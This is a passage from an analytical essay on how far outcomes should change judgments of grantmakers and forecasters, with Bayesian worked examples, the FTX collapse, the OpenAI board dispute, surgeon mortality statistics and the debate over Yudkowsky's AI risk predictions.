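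The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions, where Sanchirico saw only error. People are often unsure how confident they were. Dorst proves that learning an event happened should raise such a person's estimate of how strongly she had expected it if and only if she thinks her earlier confidence was positively correlated with the truth, meaning that it tended to be higher for things that are true. The argument doesn't apply if she knows what her earlier probability was, so a funder who wrote one down in the grant memo has no such reason to remember the outcome as more expected than it was.

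Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that Hedden is wrong about the psychologists, many of whom already recognise the principles behind his argument, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. Gerken concludes that there is ample evidence that both biases exist. Baron and Hershey's controls, for example, were meant to rule out both of Hedden's routes. Legal scholars seem to have been less careful. When Sanchirico searched the large literature applying hindsight bias to law, he found only two mentions of the reasonable use of outcomes, both in footnotes.

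Gerken's reply does not refute Hedden's main claim for judges outside the laboratory, who rarely know the odds. Hedden accepts that people can shift their judgments too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. But he warns that hiding outcomes from jurors may make their verdicts less accurate. The same risk arises when a funder gives old memos to reviewers who don't know how the grants turned out. These reviewers avoid outcome bias, but they also lose any hint from the outcome that the file was incomplete or that they have misread it. The funder could ask them for one rating before they learn the outcome and another afterwards, with a reason for any change.

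### One failure as evidence about competence

How much trust should one failure cost? Suppose that bets of a certain kind fail 40% of the time when a competent decision-maker takes them and 60% of the time when an incompetent one does. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5, in favour of incompetence. A judge who was 70% confident that the decision-maker was competent had odds of 7 to 3. After one failure they become

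7 × 0.4 to 3 × 0.6, or 2.8 to 1.8

which is a probability of about 61%. The failure is real evidence, but the judge should still think the decision-maker is probably competent. Her forecast for the next bet barely changes either, with the chance of failure rising from 46% to about 48%. Further failures would lower her confidence more, as long as the bets were independent.

If the bet had succeeded, her confidence should have risen to about 78%. If she lowers her opinion after failures, she should also be willing to raise it after successes. The 61% and the 78%, weighted by how likely each result was beforehand, average to the 70% she started with. A critic who counts every failure against a funder and attributes every success to luck will end up distrusting any funder who makes enough grants.

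The result depends heavily on the two failure rates, which are guesses. If she thinks competent people fail 20% of the time and incompetent people 80%, the ratio is 4 and her confidence falls from 70% to about 37%. Two critics looking at the same failed grant may disagree mainly because they differ on how often good grantmakers fail.

Someone judging a grantmaker usually knows more than that a grant failed, and the details can matter more than the failure itself. Suppose the grantee invented its accounts. If that happens with 2% of a competent grantmaker's grants and 10% of an incompetent one's, the ratio is 5, and a judge who was 70% confident that the grantmaker was competent should drop to about 32%. A research project that was well run but found nothing might have a ratio close to 1. Even if both grants wasted the same amount of money, the invented accounts count more against the grantmaker,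 because a competent one would have caught them more often.

### One failure as evidence about a world model

An outcome can be much stronger evidence about beliefs. Suppose a strategist spends a large budget campaigning for a law that would require licences for the most powerful AI systems. She says there is a 95% chance the law will pass, because she believes legislators follow expert opinion once experts state it clearly. A colleague thinks industry lobbying matters just as much and puts the chance at 50%. A judge considers the strategist's world model three times as likely to be right as the colleague's.

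The law fails. Failure had a 5% chance under the strategist's model and a 50% chance under the colleague's, so it favours the colleague's model by 10 to 1. The judge's probability for the strategist's model falls from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to about 23% (3 to 10). She should lower her forecast that a similar bill will pass from 84% to 60%, whereas one failure in the first competence example changed the forecast by about two percentage points.

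The failure is strong evidence against the strategist's model because she gave the law a 95% chance of passing. If she had said 60%, failure would have had a 40% chance on her model and a 50% chance on her colleague's, a ratio of only 1.25, and the judge would still be about 71% confident in her model. A highly confident forecaster also gains less credibility from success than she loses from failure. If the law had passed, the judge's confidence in the strategist's model would have risen from 75% to only about 85%.

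A funder who writes only that a grant "could do a lot of good" is hard to show wrong, because almost any result is compatible with that claim. But if the grant succeeds, a judge then has little reason to trust the funder's world model. People who state probabilities are easier to show wrong, and a judge should allow for that when comparing them with vaguer colleagues.

The calculation also assumes that the strategist's 95% forecast followed from her beliefs about how legislatures work. She may have exaggerated to win support for the campaign, or drawn too confident a conclusion from sound beliefs. In either case, the failure is evidence of a fault in her candour or forecasting, and those beliefs could still be correct.

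The rival model needs checking too. The colleague gave her a 50% chance in advance. After the vote, anyone can devise an account on which failure was almost certain, and the likelihood ratio will favour that account even more strongly than the colleague's. A judge who first hears such an account after the vote should ask how probable it would have seemed beforehand. Often the judge would have thought it very improbable, or never have considered it.

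The judge may then want to know whether the strategist was also incompetent in believing what she did. For cases that depend on someone's estimate of a risk, Wittlin proposes a two-part test. The outcome must be evidence that the estimate was wrong, and a wrong estimate must be evidence that the person was unreasonable to make it. The law's failure easily passes the first part. Whether it passes the second depends on whether the record of similar bills supported her estimate of 95%.

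### When the outcome no longer bears on the decision

Wittlin also describes a case in which the outcome is irrelevant. A father who looks after his children's savings takes half the money to a casino and bets it all on black at roulette. Their mother goes to court to have him removed as custodian. Everyone knows the chance of losing was 52.6%, so the only remaining question is whether anyone should take that risk with children's money. Whether he won or lost has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent.

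The same applies when people disagree about costs. Wittlin compares a treatment that costs $1 million and has a 25% chance of saving a life with one that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether a patient survives doesn't show which treatment was worth its price. Similarly, the failure of a $30 million grant wouldn't show that $30 million was too much to pay for a known chance of success.

Given these cases and Hedden's argument, an outcome has no bearing on the quality of a decision when the judge knows all the evidence that was available beforehand, including what the decision-maker should have found out, and how strongly that evidence supported each possible result. The outcome is then equally probable whether the decision was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

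Even for someone who knows all the earlier evidence, the outcome is still evidence about whether the world model is accurate, because good evidence can support a false belief. This may have happened to the funder who expected slow AI progress. An outcome fails to distinguish between two world models only when it was equally likely under both. Even in the casino, if the ball kept landing on red, someone should inspect the wheel, though the father's bet would be no more reckless than before.

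## The view that one dramatic failure should change little

In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Scott Alexander argues that many disasters should change people's views little, just as one red result is no reason to inspect a roulette wheel. He thinks people should estimate in advance roughly how often such disasters happen and prepare for that rate.

Alexander belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many AI safety funders and researchers come from it. Alexander wrote the essay in January 2024, after two disasters had shaken the movement within about a year.

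### A small change after a large event

Alexander's example is a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely. The chance of such a pandemic in any decade is 33% under the first theory and 10% under the second, so her forecast for the next decade is about 21%. If a leak does cause a pandemic, the first theory becomes about 76% likely and her forecast rises to 27.5%. If a decade passes without one, her forecast falls to about 20%. Alexander thinks anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so learning whether covid came from a laboratory should hardly affect the policy she favors.

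He treats the attacks of September 11, 2001 similarly. Analysts could have extrapolated from smaller attacks to predict an enormous one every fifty years or so, and set the counter-terrorism budget accordingly. When the enormous attack came, they could have left the budget unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a community of 10,000 people, of whom perhaps 1,000 have sexually harassed someone. A reader who already expected about that many learns almost nothing about the community from a news story about one of them.

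These examples are all about rates across many decades or many people. Deciding whether to trust one particular funder is a different problem, and Alexander's own exceptions cover much of it. He would change his mind a good deal after an event he had thought nearly impossible, an event that exposed a flaw in his model, or a single act that revealed how someone behaves, such as a spouse being unfaithful at the first opportunity. A grantmaker who hides a conflict of interest the first time she has one fits the last exception, but an ordinary failed grant, like one more pandemic, should change little.

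### FTX and the OpenAI board

Alexander admits to being defensive about the two disasters closest to him. The first was the fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the best-known effective altruists. He started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. In 2022, his FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone, and a jury later convicted him.

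According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three leaders of the movement in 2018 and 2019: the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, its most prominent advocate; Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant to OpenAI had given it a seat on OpenAI's board. In April 2018, Alameda's other managers had asked Bankman-Fried to resign. They wrote in a planning document that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

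Bankman-Fried also sat on the Centre's American board at the time, and left it in 2019. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre's trustees considered allegations about his business practices in 2018 and took no action. None of the early employees who spoke to TIME had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and none of those who gave warnings said they had reported a specific crime.

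The second disaster came a year after the first, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board gave no examples in public. Two of the directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back and Toner and McCauley had agreed to give up their seats. The directors knew far more than outsiders did about how Altman had dealt with them. But the dismissal failed because of how the staff and investors reacted, and the directors' private information was less useful for predicting that.

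Alexander complains that effective altruists drew opposite lessons from the two events. After FTX, people told them to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof, to insist on strong boards, to say nothing in a scandal until a lawyer approves, and to do the plainly right thing instead of something clever. After OpenAI, people told them not to accuse a chief executive without proof, to be wary of strong boards, to give their side of the story at once, and to play corporate politics. Anyone who reacts as strongly as possible to each disaster will swing from one mistake to the other. He thinks people learn when to confront a powerful founder by looking at many cases.

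The estimates behind the two slogans can be compatible even though the slogans conflict. FTX is a reason to raise the estimated chance that an admired founder is lying, and Altman's return is a reason to lower the estimated chance that a board can remove such a founder without showing its evidence. Someone who accepts both would ask questions earlier and collect documents before accusing anyone. Altman's return doesn't show that the directors were wrong about him, since the staff might have supported him whether he was candid or evasive.

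### Moving towards the critics

Within days of the FTX collapse, the pseudonymous burner (2022) warned against overreaction in *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe*. Burner argued that the fraud had no bearing on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and did not show that earning money to give it away is a poor career choice. Burner also warned readers about "nefarious actors" who were using the collapse to spread doubt.

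A commenter on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* used Bayes' rule to answer that last point. The commenter argued that if critics had long asserted something that would make the collapse more likely if true, and the movement had denied it, a rational person should move towards the critics' view, whatever their motives. The commenter recommended moving only part of the way, to somewhere around the position of a "good-faith critic".

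This is right, but the collapse supports only the particular claim that, if true, made it more likely. It doesn't support a critic's separate claim that longtermism is bad philosophy. The judge also has to know what the critics actually predicted. One critic of longtermism wrote in Salon (2022) that people like them "saw this coming from miles away". The commenter worried about claims of this kind, because people can sharpen an old, vague criticism into a prediction of exactly what happened. The commenter thought this was happening in many cases, but that some prominent critics really had predicted a crisis of power and leadership.

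Suppose a critic wrote in 2020 that the movement's dependence on a few rich donors would lead to some scandal within five years, and that the chance of a scandal was 90% if her diagnosis was right and 60% if it was wrong. A scandal would then favour her diagnosis by only 1.5 to 1. If she had instead written that a leading donor's business would prove fraudulent, the chances might have been 10% and 1%, and the fraud would favour her diagnosis by 10 to 1. A critic who made the first prediction but remembers making the second is claiming far more credit than she earned. The judge should also look for her other predictions, including those that failed.

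People in the same discussion disagreed about how visible the danger had been. One pointed out that FTX was an unregulated offshore exchange whose owner also publicly ran a hedge fund, and thought its collapse should have surprised nobody. Another, who had followed cryptocurrency news closely, replied that most insiders had considered FTX a serious and respectable company. The commenter who invoked Bayes' rule suspected that many effective altruists had never considered whether FTX was dangerous, rather than having misjudged the danger.

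Ryan Carey made a blunter comparison in a later discussion. He estimated that effective altruists are about one in a million people and found at most 0.1% of startups, yet committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. He doubts this was bad luck. The 10% figure rests on one fraud, so it is a very unstable measure of how prone to fraud the movement is, but it is still some evidence. If the world has seen about ten frauds of this size, an ordinary group with 0.1% of startups had about a 1% chance of producing at least one of them, and a group ten times as prone to fraud had nearly a 10% chance. Someone who had thought it 5% likely that the movement was the second kind of group, rather than the first, should therefore raise that to about a third after the collapse. But someone who chooses their starting estimate after the collapse will probably set it too high.

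### How success discredited the warnings

The people who had worked with Bankman-Fried in 2018 had evidence that critics lacked, but the later success of his companies made much of it less convincing before 2022. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, says those who left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless and a poor manager, and expected the firm to fail. When Alameda and FTX succeeded enormously and attracted leading investors, MacAskill took this as a sign that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of them have since told him that they had come to think the same. One former employee wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat".

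They changed their minds a great deal after one dramatic success, and Alexander's advice would have helped them. The success was strong evidence against the belief that Alameda would fail, but poor evidence about whether its founder was honest, since a founder who secretly uses his customers' money can look very successful for a while. How much this counts against MacAskill depends on which warning he heard. His summary is mostly about recklessness and management, while TIME's sources say Mac Aulay told him and others specifically that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. If the sources are right, FTX's profits were not a reason to dismiss the most important part of her warning.

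MacAskill also points out that former critics went on to advise the Future Fund, accept its grants or trade on FTX. A commenter called huw replied that this was meaningless as evidence, because people had a financial reason to stay close to FTX. That is a good reason to discount the grants and the advisory work, but a weaker one to discount the people who kept much of their own savings on the exchange, since they stood to lose that money if they were wrong.

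Even those with first-hand experience could have predicted only part of what happened at FTX. Ben West (2023) writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that he spent about three months at Alameda in early 2018 and thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive. He believes he could have predicted FTX's poor accounts, because Alameda's were also poor. But he still found it hard to understand how the accounts could have been so bad at a company that had passed an audit and satisfied major investors.

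### What one insider changed his mind about

In *My updates after FTX* (2023), Benjamin Todd, who is associated with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, went through his beliefs one by one. He had long known in theory that effective altruism might attract people who are ambitious, reckless and deceptive, but he had assumed that such people either hadn't joined or had been found out. He now thinks the movement should act as if they make up more than 1% of it.

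One per cent of a movement of 5,000 people is fifty people, and one of them may end up controlling a foundation. Todd therefore changed much of what he would do, even though one per cent sounds like the kind of small revision Alexander recommends. He stopped treating other effective altruists as more trustworthy than average, and he wants larger organisations to have boards that really assess the chief executive. He also became more sceptical of plans that depend on well-placed people making hard decisions at a crucial moment, for example inside an AI laboratory.

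He kept his other beliefs, including that the movement is right to worry about threats to humanity's survival. He argues that a pandemic researcher's failure to notice that her partner was cheating on her is no reason to ignore her warnings. He grants that someone could treat poor judgment about finance as evidence of poor judgment in general, but he isn't sure how much weight that deserves. It depends on how closely skill at assessing people correlates with skill at assessing arguments, and one fraud is hardly enough to settle that.

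Todd had earlier concluded from FTX's rapid rise that organisations should move faster and worry less about careful management. He has since reversed that view, and thinks he was probably wrong to base it on one company.

### How firm the earlier estimate was

Alexander and the commenter who defended the critics both rely on Bayes' rule, and a small calculation shows how they can still give such different advice. Suppose two funders each expect 10% of a certain kind of large bet to end in disaster. One is mostly guessing, while the other has the results of a hundred such bets. The Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, uses two numbers that work like counts of past failures and successes. The estimate is the failures divided by the total, and each new result adds one to the relevant count.

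The funder who is guessing has Beta(1, 9), as if she had seen one failure and nine successes. After one disaster, her estimate becomes

(1 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 2/11, or about 18%

Her colleague with the long record has Beta(10, 90). The same disaster takes his estimate to

(10 + 1) / (100 + 1) = 11/101, or about 10.9%

Both have calculated correctly, but her estimate nearly doubles while his hardly changes. If neither will make a bet with more than a 15% chance of disaster, she should now stop and he should carry on.

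How firmly the estimate is held matters even more for rare events. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) priors both imply a 1% failure rate, but one failure raises the first estimate to about 2% and the second to 10%.

Alexander's advice suits the funder with the long record, and the forecast in his pandemic example responds less to new evidence than it seems to. One leak raises it from about 21% to only 27.5%. A forecast based on roughly twelve decades of results would move that little, but nobody has twelve decades of experience with modern virology laboratories. His forecast moves so little because he considers only two theories, and neither allows the risk to be above 33% per decade. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 10% chance to a theory on which the risk is 90% per decade, and divides the rest equally between his two. Her forecast then starts at about 28%, and one leak raises it to 47%.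 She might reject the extra theory because most decades have passed without a known leak of this kind, but then she is relying on a record, as she should.

A few people had estimated the risk to FTX's customers before it collapsed. In March 2022, about 40 forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of FTX defaulting on any customer funds that year at 1.3%. Jonas V, commenting on MacAskill's reflections, says he had put the yearly risk of customers losing money at 10% in November 2021. He cut it to 5% in March 2022, after FTX had survived a crash in cryptocurrency prices, won investment from Sequoia and passed an audit. The collapse favours his 5% over Metaculus's 1.3% by almost 4 to 1, although he had been thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud. He lost some of his own savings. Todd adds that even someone who had put the risk at 10% would have found it hard to do much about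 it.

These forecasts were about one exchange. Effective altruists had too few very rich donors to hold a firm view of how often such people turn out to be criminals, and the short record of those donors was not reassuring. Ben Delo, who had given money to the Centre for Effective Altruism, made his fortune from another cryptocurrency exchange. In 2020, American prosecutors charged him with failing to guard against money laundering, and he later received 30 months' probation. According to Semafor, the Centre responded by promising a policy for checking all its donors.

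A much longer record of fraud was available outside the movement. MacAskill now says that fraud is surprisingly common, that people should expect more of it in poorly regulated industries, and that white-collar criminals often have good reputations beforehand. He also says it would have helped to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Someone who had started from that record and checked whether FTX had a working board could have held a firm and fairly high estimate of the danger, and the collapse would have changed it little. MacAskill lists these points among the lessons he learned from FTX, which suggests that he had not started from that record. That omission is better evidence about the judgment of the people who relied on Bankman-Fried than the collapse is, because they could have corrected it in 2021.

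## How many outcomes it takes to tell good judgment from bad

In the earlier example, where bets failed 40% of the time for competent people and 60% for incompetent ones, one failure lowered a judge's confidence that the decision-maker was competent from 70% to 61%. At these failure rates, evidence accumulates slowly even over a series of independent bets.

Suppose the decision-maker has made five bets and three have failed. 32% of competent decision-makers would do at least as badly, compared with 68% of incompetent ones. Among the competent, about 23% would have exactly three failures, 8% would have four and 1% would have five.

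Each failure multiplies the odds of incompetence by 1.5, and each success divides them by 1.5. A success therefore cancels a failure, and the judge only needs to know how many more failures than successes there were. She ends up at 61% after one failure, after three failures and two successes, or after 23 failures and 22 successes.

### Why it takes about forty bets

A judge might want evidence of 20 to 1 before taking away a decision-maker's budget. Evidence that strong would lower her confidence in the decision-maker from 70% to about 10%. She would need to see eight more failures than successes, which give a ratio of about 26 to 1, because seven give only about 17 to 1.

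To find out how long that takes, it helps to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A failure adds the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405, to the evidence of incompetence, and a success takes the same amount away. An incompetent decision-maker fails six times in ten, so each bet adds on average

0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081

This average log likelihood ratio per bet, 0.081, is only a fifth of what one failure adds, because successes cancel most of the evidence from failures. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and 3.0 divided by 0.081 is about 37, so an incompetent decision-maker takes about 37 bets on average to produce evidence of 20 to 1. The true average is 40, because the evidence reaches 20 to 1 at 7.4 more failures than successes, which has to be rounded up to 8. Someone who makes two large bets a year would need about twenty years.

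Even among competent people, about 4% would at some point have eight more failures than successes if they kept betting indefinitely.

A foundation could instead set a fixed trial period and keep only the grantmakers whose successes outnumber their failures. After five bets, it would dismiss 32% of the competent ones and keep 32% of the incompetent ones. Both error rates fall to 21% after 15 bets, 15% after 25 and about 7% after 51. They fall slowly because chance variation also grows with the number of bets. After 25 bets, an incompetent grantmaker has on average five more failures than successes, but the standard deviation of that difference is also about five.

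The wait depends heavily on how far apart the failure rates are.

| Failure rate if competent | Failure rate if incompetent | Likelihood ratio of one failure | Average number of bets to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 1.2 | 149 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 37 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 4 |

Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of bets.

Nobody has measured which row fits AI safety, but work on other social outcomes suggests that luck plays a large part. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with an unusually large amount of data, including how identical content had done before, their best model explained less than half of the variation. They also describe an earlier model in which a user's past success was by far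 the most useful predictor. That model was right on average but explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts. Similarly, a grantmaker's record could be the best available guide to how her next grant will turn out and still predict the result poorly.

Investment funds have much longer records than grantmakers, and markets price their results every day. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, cite an analysis by Barras and others that tried to separate the funds' skill from their luck. It classed 0.6% of funds as skilled, 75.4% as having just enough skill to cover their costs, and 24% as having too little. Many more than 0.6% must have had good years. *The fair reward problem* also warns that rewarding short-term success encourages gambling, and a short trial period for grantmakers could do the same.

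### What surgeons' death rates can show

Surgery has better data than AI safety in almost every respect. Surgeons repeat the same operation, hospitals record whether the patient survived, and each surgeon can be compared with a national average. In June 2013, the English National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Within weeks, Kate Walker and colleagues argued in the *Lancet* that many of these surgeons did too few operations for anyone to identify the bad surgeons from their death rates.

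Researchers counted a surgeon as performing poorly if the surgeon's patients died at twice the national rate, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*. A typical bowel cancer surgeon did about 10 operations a year. Surgeons would have to do ten times as many for a year's figures to identify even 60% of the poor performers, according to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Over three years, about three quarters of heart surgeons did enough operations for a reliable check, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons did.

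*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) later examined six types of operation across the UK. For cancers of the gullet and stomach, 4.5% of patients died within 90 days. There would be an 80% chance of detecting a doubled death rate only after a surgeon had done about 300 of these operations. The median surgeon had done 23 in two years, and at that pace 300 would take 26 years. For colon cancer, where 3% of patients died, the median surgeon had done 55 operations in three years. With 55 operations per surgeon, the published figures would identify only about 20 of every 100 surgeons whose patients died at three times the national rate.

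The numbers are so large because deaths are rare. If a normal surgeon's death rate is 4.5% and a bad surgeon's is 9%, each death doubles the odds that the surgeon is bad, but each survival lowers them by only about 5%. Most patients survive, so most operations provide little evidence. In thyroid surgery, where about one patient in 1,250 dies in hospital, Harrison and colleagues doubt that a surgeon's entire career would usually be enough to reveal a death rate five times the average.

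A clean record can be misleading. All but one of the surgeons in the published figures had an acceptable death rate, but Harrison and colleagues say this isn't reliable evidence that those surgeons were performing acceptably. Similarly, if disasters are rare even under badly run boards, a few years without one are weak evidence that a board member is good at the job.

Both groups of researchers recommend looking at outcomes that happen more often, and judging hospitals instead of individual surgeons when numbers are low. A foundation could check whether grantees hired the people they said they would, finished the work and kept proper accounts. This would give it several results per grant, some within months. But a grantmaker can do well on all of these checks while funding research that makes no difference to safety. Judging the whole foundation also gives a larger sample, but it doesn't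 show who made which decision.

More detail about each case may not be enough to tell good judgment from bad. The review *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an American study by Quinn and others that used 30 months of detailed records on 2,724 physicians. The median reliability of its seven outcome measures was 0.1, meaning that only about a tenth of the variation in recorded results reflected real differences between the physicians.

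### Whether forecasts can enlarge the sample

A board member may vote only once on whether to dismiss a chief executive, but she can make a hundred forecasts in a year. Suppose one forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, and another's come true 65% of the time. By the same calculation as before, it would take about 50 of the second forecaster's predictions, on average, to produce 20-to-1 evidence that she is right 65% of the time rather than 80%. A grantmaker who attached five dated predictions to each grant would have 50 after ten grants.

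Forecasts help distinguish good judgment from bad only if they resemble the judgments that matter. Martin and colleagues complain that people cite success on easy predictions as evidence that harder predictions are possible. Someone who is good at predicting whether a grantee will publish on time may still be bad at predicting whether the research will matter in ten years.

Few prominent people in AI safety have a long list of scored forecasts, so critics and admirers usually judge them by what they have said over the years. The best-known example is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he did as much as anyone to spread the idea that advanced AI could kill everyone. By 2022, he was writing that this was almost certain. Garfinkel, who researches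 AI governance, put the risk this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also designing a programming language for this purpose, Flare, which it promised would solve problems no other language realistically could.

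The next examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that could improve its own code. In Garfinkel's reading, the AI would need little computing power and would go from having hardly any effect on the world to taking it over soon afterwards. Garfinkel thinks the arguments for this scenario were much too weak to support Yudkowsky's confidence in it. He says the same of Yudkowsky's view in the early 2010s that AI had roughly a 50% chance of causing human extinction, and of Yudkowsky's later use of "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about rational choice and are supposed to show something about how advanced AI systems will behave.

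Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have learned from these mistakes. Yudkowsky had disowned his early work and written at length about what was wrong with it. But Garfinkel remembered those essays as mostly about why Yudkowsky had been slow to see the danger of AI, rather than why he had been so sure of his predictions.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad practice, even when the writer admits it, but hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

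### The replies

Richard Ngo, who judged other people's records harshly in his 2026 essay, defended Yudkowsky's. He argued that nobody could write a similar post about most other researchers because they had never made big claims. Predicting the future of a new field is much harder than predicting next year's events, and he called a mixed record "the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he thought people mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been better at this than almost anyone.

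Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. He imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. Their estimates were now closer to the pessimist's, but that didn't show that 50% had been reasonable.

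Which skill matters depends on the decision. A young researcher looking for a neglected problem could benefit from listening to Yudkowsky even if his probabilities are too high. A funder dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs accurate probabilities. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in more than half of futures.

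Oliver Habryka objected that half of the examples were more than 15 years old, and compared the earliest to a high-school essay. He also noted that Yudkowsky had called his 2001 dates "only a guess". Garfinkel replied that few twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it, and that the old prediction closely resembled the new one. Both have a point, because a mistake from 1999 is evidence about someone's current judgment to the extent that they still think the same way. The resemblance is some evidence that Yudkowsky still thought the same way, but more than twenty years had passed, and the essays disowning his early work are some evidence that he had changed.

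People also disagreed about whether any of this should count as a track record. Some reserve that term for a series of dated predictions with stated probabilities, which anyone can score. Yudkowsky had mostly avoided making such predictions about AI. He thought that naming particular years was harmful, and that any probabilities he put into words might be "stupider than my intuitions". By the strict standard, he had no record of success, and Garfinkel's list couldn't establish a record of failure, because that standard excludes informal successes and failures alike.

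### How the predictions look in late 2026

The nanotechnology prediction and Yudkowsky's 2008 to 2010 date for his own AI were still clearly wrong. The idea that powerful AI would come out of a basement has also fared badly. The most capable systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power, and vast numbers of people were using AI well before any takeover.

Other parts of the 2008 debate look better for Yudkowsky. A few general methods have spread from one field to the next, whereas Hanson expected AI to need many separate modules and praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, already thought in 2022 that the spread of general methods fitted Yudkowsky's side better. Hanson had been closer on the importance of computing power and data. We don't yet know whether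 AI that helps build its successors will cause a sudden leap. AI now does a good deal of that work, so a leap is harder to dismiss than it was in 2022, but so far the change has taken years and involved several competing companies.

The extinction estimate can't be scored yet. It had no date, and both an optimist and a pessimist could have expected humanity to survive until 2026. If Yudkowsky proved right, nobody would be left to credit him, so a record of such forecasts can contain failures and open cases but no successes. The coherence arguments are even harder to score because they don't predict a particular event. After reading the replies, Garfinkel said he might drop that example.

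Even a prediction with a specific date can be used as evidence for or against the forecaster's judgment. In 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level. One commenter listed this as a failure, while another called it a success because almost everyone else at the time would have given such an AI practically no chance of arriving in the 2020s. The second reading has gained support now that even Coefficient Giving concedes that people with short timelines look increasingly correct. But in 2001 Yudkowsky's estimate was 2008 or 2010, so his admirers and critics can each accurately quote a date that supports their view.

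### What happens when someone picks the examples

Martin and colleagues say that nobody can reliably estimate a forecaster's accuracy from isolated predictions, especially ones selected after the results are known. Sornette and colleagues retell an example from finance. A portfolio manager, Leinweber, searched a United Nations database for whatever had best predicted the American stock market, and found that it was butter production in Bangladesh. He published the result as a joke, but people still contacted him hoping to make money from it.

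Suppose a critic presents five of a decision-maker's failed predictions. If the decision-maker made only those five, and the failure rates are again 40% for a competent person and 60% for an incompetent one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the critic chose them from ten predictions, the chance of finding at least five failures is 37% for a competent person and 83% for an incompetent one, a ratio of about 2.3. If the critic chose them from fifty, even a competent person would have about twenty failures, so the critic could almost certainly have found five in either case. The ratio is then close to 1, and the list is almost no evidence of incompetence.

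The judge therefore has to ask how likely the critic was to find such a list, which depends on how many predictions the critic could search. Habryka made this point when he said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. If he could, Garfinkel's list would hardly distinguish Yudkowsky from the others. Habryka didn't write such a post, so his claim is also untested.

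Selected failures can still be strong evidence if a competent person would rarely have any. Suppose someone makes fifty predictions, each with 99% confidence, and a critic finds two that failed. If such predictions come true 99% of the time, the chance of two or more failures is about 9%. If they come true only 90% of the time, the chance is about 97%. The failures therefore favour the second possibility by a ratio of almost 11 to 1, even though the critic ignored every success. This is the best defence of Garfinkel's method, because he was mainly accusing Yudkowsky of overconfidence. But it requires knowing how confident Yudkowsky was in each prediction, and he had presented both of the clearest misses as guesses, at least about the dates.

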